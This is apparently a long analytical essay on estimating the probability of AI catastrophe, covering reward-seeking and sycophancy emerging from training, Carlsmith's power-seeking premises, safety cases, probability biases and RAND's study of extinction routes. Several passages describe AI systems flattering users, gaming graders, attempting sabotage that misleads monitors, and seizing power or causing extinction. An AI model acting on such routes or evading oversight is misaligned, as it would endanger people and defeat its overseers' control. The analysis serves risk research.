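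Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each flattering answer 10 percent more likely and every other answer 10 percent less likely. The covariance between being flattering and the relative change in likelihood is 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 55 percent. It rises even if the reward was for accuracy and the flattering answers just happened to be accurate more often.

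Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. A user suggested an answer each time, and the training rewarded only correct answers. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The equation closely tracked the change. However, calculating ω requires the model as it is after the training step, so the equation accounts only for a change that has already happened. Researchers can't use it to predict which habits a much more capable system will pick up as it learns to earn the reward.

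Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait spread. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards and providing it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety in the training makes this reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start.

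Experiments so far have had mixed results. Apollo and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of an OpenAI model sided more with their grader than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes the same kind of test on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That test did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow. A mature theory would predict how much training, and how varied, is needed to produce the effect.

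Results also depend on what a theory assumes about the system. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, built an economic model in which an agent adjusts its preferences to fit its training, then acts on them in situations the training didn't cover. Preferences that change easily help when the trainer knows which preferences are possible and full agreement with the trainer is one of them. Otherwise they can do harm. Nobody knows which case describes advanced AI.

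### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
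| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways on a very large scale | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

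Multiplying the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain of premises gives about 5 percent. The chain is less specific than a concrete scenario because it specifies what would have to be true at each stage but not how a system would take power. Critics can still dispute any premise. The record of 2026 makes the first two much harder to doubt, and setting both to 100 percent raises the total to about 10 percent. Carlsmith had already raised his estimate to above 10 percent in 2022.

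The third premise is harder to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI companies will end up with systems whose motives are nothing like ours. Carlsmith (2025) answers in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that such a system could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Neither view follows from an established theory of what training produces.

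Yudkowsky has a more general objection to such chains, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1, and they often forget that clearing one hurdle makes the next easier to clear, so they multiply many moderate probabilities and get a small one. Soares made this objection to Carlsmith's report. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises by 10 to 20 points each, to 80, 90, 60, 80 and 60 percent, increases the overall probability from 5 to 20 percent.

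A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. But it can leave out steps that a catastrophe would need, and every missing step makes the total too high. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast drew about AI. In 76 percent of cases, the argument relied on at least one unstated premise.

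I think the direction of the bias depends mostly on which outcome gets broken into steps.

If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control and gives each a 65 percent chance, multiplying them gives about a 7.5 percent chance of staying in control, or a risk of over 90 percent. Carlsmith uses the same method, but multiplies the steps that lead to catastrophe. A sensible check is to write the chain both ways and ask why the answers differ.

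Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk are mostly about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do now and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, though evidence on the second might come too late.

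### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind for an AI model is the argument from inability, that the model cannot do the harm even if it tries or somebody asks it to. The developer lists the dangerous tasks, finds easier tasks that any model capable of the dangerous ones could do, and shows that the model fails at them. This argument has a great advantage over other safety arguments because it doesn't depend on the model's motives.

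An argument from inability works only while the model fails the relevant test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to attack software, so that result cannot support such an argument. The argument can also be wrong about a model that does fail. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model, and the main difference was that OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next for the higher score. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, an assessor who saw only the lower score, 62.7 percent, would have badly underestimated the model. Someone else could also write better software later and raise the score without changing the model.

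Companies therefore rely more on arguing that the model has no inclination to do serious harm and that safeguards would catch it if it tried. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, which METR reviewed, combined these two arguments. Apollo's staff will test claims of the same kind from OpenAI. In July 2026, the case that Anthropic's models posed low risk could not rest on inability alone either, because METR thought they might have crossed a capability threshold.

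These arguments are harder to check because models may recognise tests of their inclinations, and safeguards can fail for the same reason that the model misbehaves, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. Suppose that one session in a million includes a sabotage attempt and that monitors miss one attempt in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected attempt in ten million sessions. But if the model's reasoning misleads the monitor in the same sessions in which the model attempts sabotage, nearly all the attempts could go undetected, and the rate would be close to one in a million.

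The research behind safety cases has also had little outside checking. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or attempt to refute its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations in some depth. Because the sample is small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

### Applying the error formula in both directions

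Suppose a company's safety case puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that the case has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 percent if it did. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, the total is

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The company's own figure contributes less than a thousandth of this. The rest comes from the reviewers' two guesses, so those are what people should argue about. If the risk given a flaw were one in ten thousand instead of 1 percent, the total would be only about one in 90,000.

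Now suppose somebody argues that catastrophe is 99 percent certain. If the argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 percent without it, the total is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.80

The chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen from 1 percent to about 20 percent. An 80 percent risk is still terrible, but the increase matters to anyone deciding whether precautions are worth the effort.

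Correcting for possible flaws in an argument usually changes middling estimates less than extreme ones. If the argument behind Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, the corrected figure is between 4 and 24 percent, and it reaches 24 only if catastrophe is certain whenever the argument fails. If the risk in that case is 10 percent, the total is about 6 percent. An estimate of 5 percent can rise at most twentyfold, while an estimate of one in a million can rise a thousandfold. People who give middling estimates have often already allowed for some of their doubts, in which case the correction counts those doubts twice.

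A middling estimate can still change a lot if the argument behind it is probably wrong. Someone who gives Carlsmith's chain an 80 percent chance of being badly flawed, and thinks the risk would then be negligible, should estimate the risk at about 1 percent. For strangelets, physicists had other reasons to expect a low risk if one safety argument failed. But people who disagree about AI risk often disagree just as much about what the risk would be if the argument were flawed, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

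### How well people and models judge safety research

The formula also needs a probability that an argument is flawed, and somebody has to judge it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a related skill, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

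Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After a discussion, it matched 68 percent of the time when the researcher was strongly confident. Some of the early disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77 percent of the time.

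Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of pairs. The other models did about as well as chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to.

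The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Reviewers of a real safety case would have weeks, and they would be looking for flaws in a finished argument rather than guessing which research will be useful. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about safety cases.

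Agreement can also understate how often people are right. If every pair has a correct answer and researchers make independent mistakes, two people who are each right 80 percent of the time will agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

which happens to be the figure for confident judgements after discussion. If researchers share the same misconceptions, though, they can agree often and still be wrong.

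Suppose a reviewer of safety cases is also right 80 percent of the time, and 30 of every 100 cases have a serious flaw. The reviewer will approve 56 of the 70 sound cases and 6 of the 30 flawed ones, so about 10 percent of the approved cases are flawed, as in the example of the one-in-a-million safety case. If a second, equally accurate reviewer made mistakes independently of the first, about 2.6 percent of the cases approved by both would be flawed. A reviewer who was right only 60 percent of the time, which was Fable 5's score on research proposals, would approve 42 sound cases and 12 flawed ones, so about 22 percent of the approved cases would be flawed, compared with 30 percent of all cases before review.

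## Giving weight to scenarios nobody has listed

Reviewers can check every argument in a safety case, correctly find each one sound, and still miss a danger that nobody wrote down. Hazard lists often end with a line for "other causes", and someone has to decide how much weight to give it. Psychologists have found that people usually give it too little.

### A car that will not start

Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors and waste sites using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when large parts of a fault tree are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment.

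Students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each one caused. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned all the groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

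Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "other" and 39 percent to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 percent under "other", but they put 14 percent there and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

| Who answered, and what their tree lacked | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | What it should have been |
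|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", while students with the same tree moved 16 percent. The two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

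The students may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. That is sensible for a car manual but much less so for a new technology, where the people listing the causes may not know the main ones either. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimate of the whole risk.

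### Breaking a category into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If H is one description and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is

s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Replacing "an accident" with "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is called unpacking. It usually increases the support for an accident and so raises its judged probability. Unpacking the alternative lowers it.

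*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports the same effect in doctors. The researchers described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50 percent. The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On average, this group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

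In another test, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which were dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living between one and ten years, and living longer than that. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164 percent.

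When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his stay in hospital or die there, the averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to almost 100. This suggests that people don't simply overrate whatever a questioner asks about. The error appears when the alternative is a mixture of several things. *Memory and Probability* explains that the members of a category such as "other causes of death" have little in common, so thinking of the category doesn't bring many of them to mind.

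Unpacking also changes what people do. Medical students read the same description of a woman with a fever and a headache, along with a sentence about possible diagnoses. When the sentence mentioned only sinusitis, 20 percent recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32 percent did.

People are therefore likely to give a higher probability of AI catastrophe after hearing a list of ways it could happen. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, that would mean listing the ways people could notice and stop a dangerous system in as much detail as the ways it could escape their control.

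### When detail makes a story convincing

A scenario becomes less probable with every detail added to it, because all the details have to be true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more probable, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

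Experts also made the error of judging a combination more likely than one of its parts. When doctors ranked the likelihood of symptoms in a patient with a blood clot in the lung, most ranked a common and a rare symptom together as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Across five such problems, the doctors made this error 91 percent of the time. Training in statistics did help in a simple version of the Linda problem, where 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

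Adding a cause to a scenario is especially likely to make it seem more probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and the typical answer was 2.2 percent. Other students, asked about an earthquake in California causing such a flood, typically answered 3.1 percent. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July, professional forecasters gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a 0.14 percent chance. Others gave a 0.47 percent chance to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

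The fault tree experiments suggest that assessors should raise their estimates to allow for what is missing, while the conjunction experiments suggest lowering them when a story is vivid. It isn't always clear which correction applies. The two flood estimates can't both be right, but we can't tell from them which is wrong. If the earthquake flood had a 3.1 percent chance, the students who heard only about a flood had forgotten earthquakes and guessed too low. If all such floods together had a 2.2 percent chance, the students who heard about the earthquake found the story too convincing.

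Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stirring the imagination and showing that something could happen. They warned against using them as the main way to judge probability, partly because people favour one chain of likely steps over an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A story with five steps, each 70 percent likely given the ones before, has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If there are 200 independent routes to the same disaster, each with a chance of one in a thousand, the probability that at least one of them happens is about 18 percent, even though each route alone would seem too unlikely to worry about.

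### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesian reasoning has a place for what is missing. After listing the hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, one adds a catch-all hypothesis C, which is that none of them is true. If the evidence is E, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the catch-all as

P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) / P(E)

where P(E) adds up the contributions of every listed hypothesis and of C itself. A listed hypothesis usually makes some prediction, so one can say how probable the evidence would be if it were true. The catch-all makes none, because it is a mixture of all the theories that nobody has stated. Its likelihood, P(E given C), would be an average over those theories.

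In a hypothetical case, investigators of a failed pump give one cause a 60 percent chance, another 30 percent, and reserve 10 percent for causes they haven't listed. They then get a test result that would have a 1 percent chance if the first cause were correct and a 2 percent chance if the second were.

| Assumed chance of the result under the catch-all | New probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
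| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 81% |

The investigators can still compare the two named causes, which are now equally likely whatever they assume about the catch-all. Such a comparison is enough for choosing between rival theories, but a risk assessment requires the total chance of disaster from all causes.

Evidence that is unlikely under every listed theory should make people take more seriously the catch-all, which is the possibility that none of those theories is right. For example, the unexpected power of the Castle Bravo bomb gave its designers good reason to think that something outside their model had happened, even before they knew what it was. But they couldn't have used the catch-all to predict the extra power before the test.

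### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that scientists should expect to have missed serious alternatives to their theories. They often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford found that nineteenth-century scientists studying heredity repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they had and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that cells all over the body shed tiny particles that gathered in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

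If past scientists kept missing good alternatives, present ones probably do too. Critics answer that science now has far more researchers, better instruments and theories that have passed much harder tests. Both sides have a point, but their dispute matters less for assessing a risk than for judging whether a theory is true. An unconceived theory threatens a safety argument only if it predicts a different outcome for the planned activity. Newton's theory, for instance, is still accurate enough for most asteroids.

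Unlisted routes to disaster can only add to the total risk, but there may also be unlisted obstacles that make the listed routes less likely. For example, physicists who calculated how fast a black hole would consume the Earth might have missed a reason why it could never form. An assessor who reserves some probability for ignorance therefore has to say what that ignorance covers. Nineteenth-century biology shows that the reserve should be larger than zero, but it can't be used to determine how large the reserve should be for a collider or an AI system.

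### Counting kinds that have appeared once

Statisticians can sometimes calculate how much is missing. The method that Good published in 1953 is called the Good–Turing estimate, because Good credited the idea to Alan Turing. It puts the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind at

n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a factory has recorded 200 faults of 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have appeared only once. The chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6 percent.

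The reason is that a fault chosen at random from the 200, had it come last, would have been new only if no other fault in the record was of the same kind. This is true of 12 of the 200 faults.

The estimate needs a long record from a stable source, and no such record exists for global catastrophes caused by technology. With no events, the formula gives zero divided by zero. With three catastrophes of three different kinds, it would give 100 percent, which would be almost uninformative.

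Applying the method to written scenarios, such as the twelve that Stix and colleagues collected, would only predict what authors will write. If most of the twelve appeared in only one publication, the next publication would probably contain a new scenario. But authors choose scenarios because they are interesting or easy to explain, and there is no reason to expect a catastrophe to resemble their choices.

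Two teams can roughly estimate how many failures they have both missed by making separate lists. Suppose one team finds 20 ways a system could fail, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first one found, so it has perhaps found half of all the failures, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams have listed 25, leaving about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method works only if the teams search independently. Two teams with the same training may produce nearly identical lists, and the estimate of missing failures would then be close to zero even if both teams had missed many. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the missing failures are.

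### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

When there are no past cases to count, a single probability can hide how little anyone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes separately reporting the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

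Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You could reasonably give three answers about the next roll, each to a slightly different question.

- If asked how strongly the evidence supports a star, you can say 1/6, because you know of one star among six faces. This is the belief in a star.
- If asked for the probability of a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.
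- If asked how far a star remains possible, you can say 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. This is the plausibility of a star.

Belief and plausibility come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which extends probability to cases where the evidence leaves something open. An assessor divides a total of 1 between certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates probability as

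C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and a sceptical group put it at 0.1 percent. Each figure could come from very different views of the evidence.

| Stated probability | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
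| 25% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% |

A person in the top row thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while a person in the next row has almost no evidence either way. Both would give the same number, but more research might change only the second person's mind. In the last two rows, the worried and the sceptical person have the same belief in catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doubts that the real groups were like this. The worried group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, and the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the two groups probably differed about the evidence both for and against catastrophe.

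A difficulty with the method is that somebody still has to choose what to assume about the possibilities nobody has seen. In the second row of the table, evidence that covers 0.4 percent of the question produces a probability of 25 percent, because the formula assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. Splitting the unknown part evenly between catastrophe and safety would give almost 50 percent. For the die, an even split would give 5/12 instead of 1/3.

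Combining experts adds another choice. Take two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If everything else they would say is "I don't know", their combined belief rises to

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

and the plausibility is 100 percent. If they are instead 85 and 80 percent certain that there will be no catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule combines them into a belief of 4.2 percent, lower than either expert's own figure. The rule treats each expert's doubts as fresh evidence for safety. Yager's rule, which counts disagreement between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

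Lohn concedes that having several rules, which sometimes give strange results, is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at judging belief than probability. A scenario that nobody has investigated can also have high plausibility simply because there is little evidence against it. Still, asking experts for the strength of the evidence on each side, as well as a probability, would show whether a low probability comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence. Someone who accepts the supernova argument for RHIC would assign a strangelet disaster a belief of zero and a plausibility of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, but nobody can yet credibly assign such a low plausibility to a catastrophe from advanced AI.

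### Whether there is a right number

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay published on LessWrong in 2026, argues that the probability of a catastrophe from AI is not canonical. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable people who start from different scientific frameworks would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical even though nobody has seen such an impact, because measurements of orbits bear directly on it. The essay's argument goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that forecasters have a sound method for estimating such probabilities, because it is meant to apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

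By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two theories only if one of them predicts it better. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety both predict that nothing terrible will have happened yet, the lack of disasters hardly changes the odds between them, which the essay calls evidential screening. Someone who began with odds of nine to one in favor of doom should still hold about the same odds, and so should someone who began with nine to one against it.

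A Bayesian might hope that averaging over many theories would bring the two people closer together. The essay replies that a framework can change the weight of whole groups of theories. Bayesians often give simpler theories more weight, but a theory that is simple to state in one set of concepts may be clumsy in another, much as a short program in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose one group of theories implies an 80 percent risk and another implies 2 percent. A framework that gives the high-risk group nine-tenths of the weight produces a total of

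0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 72 percent

while a framework that gives it one-tenth produces about 10 percent. The gap can't grow without limit, because any theory can be translated at a finite cost in length, but it can still cover most of the disputed range.

New evidence may not narrow the disagreement either, and could widen it. If an AI model finds many security holes, one person might conclude that AI abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while another might see a warning that will lead governments to act.

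The algebra holds if the evidence fails to separate the theories. The essay goes too far when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the original odds in place. A theory that predicts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year gives a thousand quiet years a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

so such a record would count against it by a factor of more than 20,000. Only a theory that predicts a long quiet period before the disaster would escape, such as the view that AI becomes dangerous only beyond a certain level of ability.

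The essay also argues that some catastrophes are impossible to define exactly. No finite simulation of the future can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", for example, because people might recover later. This is a good reason to avoid the word "permanent" in a forecast, but it doesn't affect a question such as whether everyone will be dead by 2100, which will have a definite answer by then.

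Its proposed remedy is for people with rival frameworks to agree in advance on an observable event that would have to precede the catastrophe, and on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. One suggestion is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of computing power illegally and on its own. Agreeing only that the event must come first would not be enough, because one side could later treat it as a sign that catastrophe was coming and the other as a useful warning, leaving their disagreement unresolved.

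### Odds implied by a decision

Bayesians argue that people who refuse to state a probability still take a position on the odds when they act. Suppose a precaution would do as much harm as 1,000 deaths and would eliminate a risk of killing eight billion people. On a simple count of expected deaths, declining it makes sense only if the risk is below one in eight million. A company that says nobody knows the probability but declines the precaution is acting as though the risk were below that figure.

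An old argument also supports making one's odds obey the rules of probability. If the Tel Aviv doctors' averages were prices for tickets that each pay $100 if a given outcome happens, someone who bought all four would pay $164 and be certain to get back only $100.

These arguments show that decisions imply something about probabilities, but not that there is one correct figure. Declining the precaution implies that the risk is below one in eight million, but not how far below. People can also sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. Those who put it at 10 percent and those who put it at 72 percent should both pay for this precaution. A permanent halt to AI development would be far harder to agree on, because it would also give up whatever lives and discoveries AI might bring. If someone values those benefits so highly that a halt is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds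 30 percent, whether they should support one depends on which of the two frameworks they use.

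## Concrete scenarios of AI catastrophe and what they established

People who start from different frameworks might still narrow their disagreement by writing out how a catastrophe would happen and examining each step. Several groups have tried this since 2025. One looked for a way AI could kill everyone, another wrote a story about the next few years with specific dates, and others described a slow loss of human influence.

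### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began as sceptics, hypothesising that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

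They examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale.

- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.
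- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.
- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, but deliberate heating might not. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team found it unclear what part AI would play.

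These results are more worrying than the sceptical tone of Vermeer's article suggests, because the team could dismiss only one of the three routes chosen in advance.

The nuclear result is also the most secure, because it depends on the size of the arsenal. If firing every warhead would leave survivors, it doesn't matter how an AI got control of the warheads, so the argument covers methods the team didn't think of. The result would be less secure if the team had only failed to find a way for an AI to launch the weapons, because a cleverer team might find one. The argument doesn't cover nuclear war combined with other methods, and the report accepts that combining methods would make extinction more likely. It adds that a small surviving population might not withstand the next natural disaster.

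Working through the routes exposed steps that are easy to overlook. The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. For example, somebody would have to maintain the power stations and computers while the AI tracked down the remaining survivors. If all four are necessary, preventing any one of them would stop the AI from causing extinction.

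### Taking control without killing everyone

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND examined the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had taken power in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

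This weakens the four-part test, because an AI that controlled a living population would not have to manage without people from the start. It could make them maintain its machines until the machines could maintain themselves.

The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the reply implies, because a German army had already invaded. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, and the reply only suggests possibilities, such as manipulating public opinion or hiring people with stolen money. One commenter asked why the reply didn't give a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. According to the reply itself, such scenarios are speculative, and calculation could do little to confirm or refute them.

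However, RAND tested only three ways of killing everyone, while much of the concern about AI is that people will lose control. Even if RAND had ruled out all three, this would not have set an upper limit on the risk from the routes it left out. The geoengineering result shows that enough heating would kill everyone, but not how likely an AI is to cause that much heating.

### From observed failures to permanent loss

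RAND concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an AI catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm. The two claims are compatible because Sienicki and Sienicki also consider two outcomes besides extinction: a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and perhaps prosper but lose all real influence over the future. Killing the last isolated survivors would probably take deliberate effort, but people could lose their influence without anyone intending it.

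They trace a route to disaster and ask at each stage what could stop it. The route begins when an AI system causes harm in the real world. The harm then spreads, people fail to contain it, the damage reaches the scale of a whole civilisation, and the survivors cannot recover. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a faulty AI system shutting down a power grid would show that AI can cause a blackout, but not that the blackout would spread to other countries or that people would be unable to restore power.

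Sienicki and Sienicki separate observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes. Researchers have observed AI systems using tools and carrying out long sequences of actions, and have studied how failures spread through connected networks. It is still unclear how much authority people will give future systems and how well safeguards will work. The most speculative steps are the final ones, from a severe disaster to a permanent one. A scenario can therefore begin with well-documented events and end with conjecture, and a reader may not notice where the evidence stops.

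They also write the total risk as a sum, so that nobody forgets the slow routes:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

- E is any of the three permanent outcomes.
- C is a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation.
- Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if C happens.
- The last term covers permanent outcomes that arrive without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of influence.

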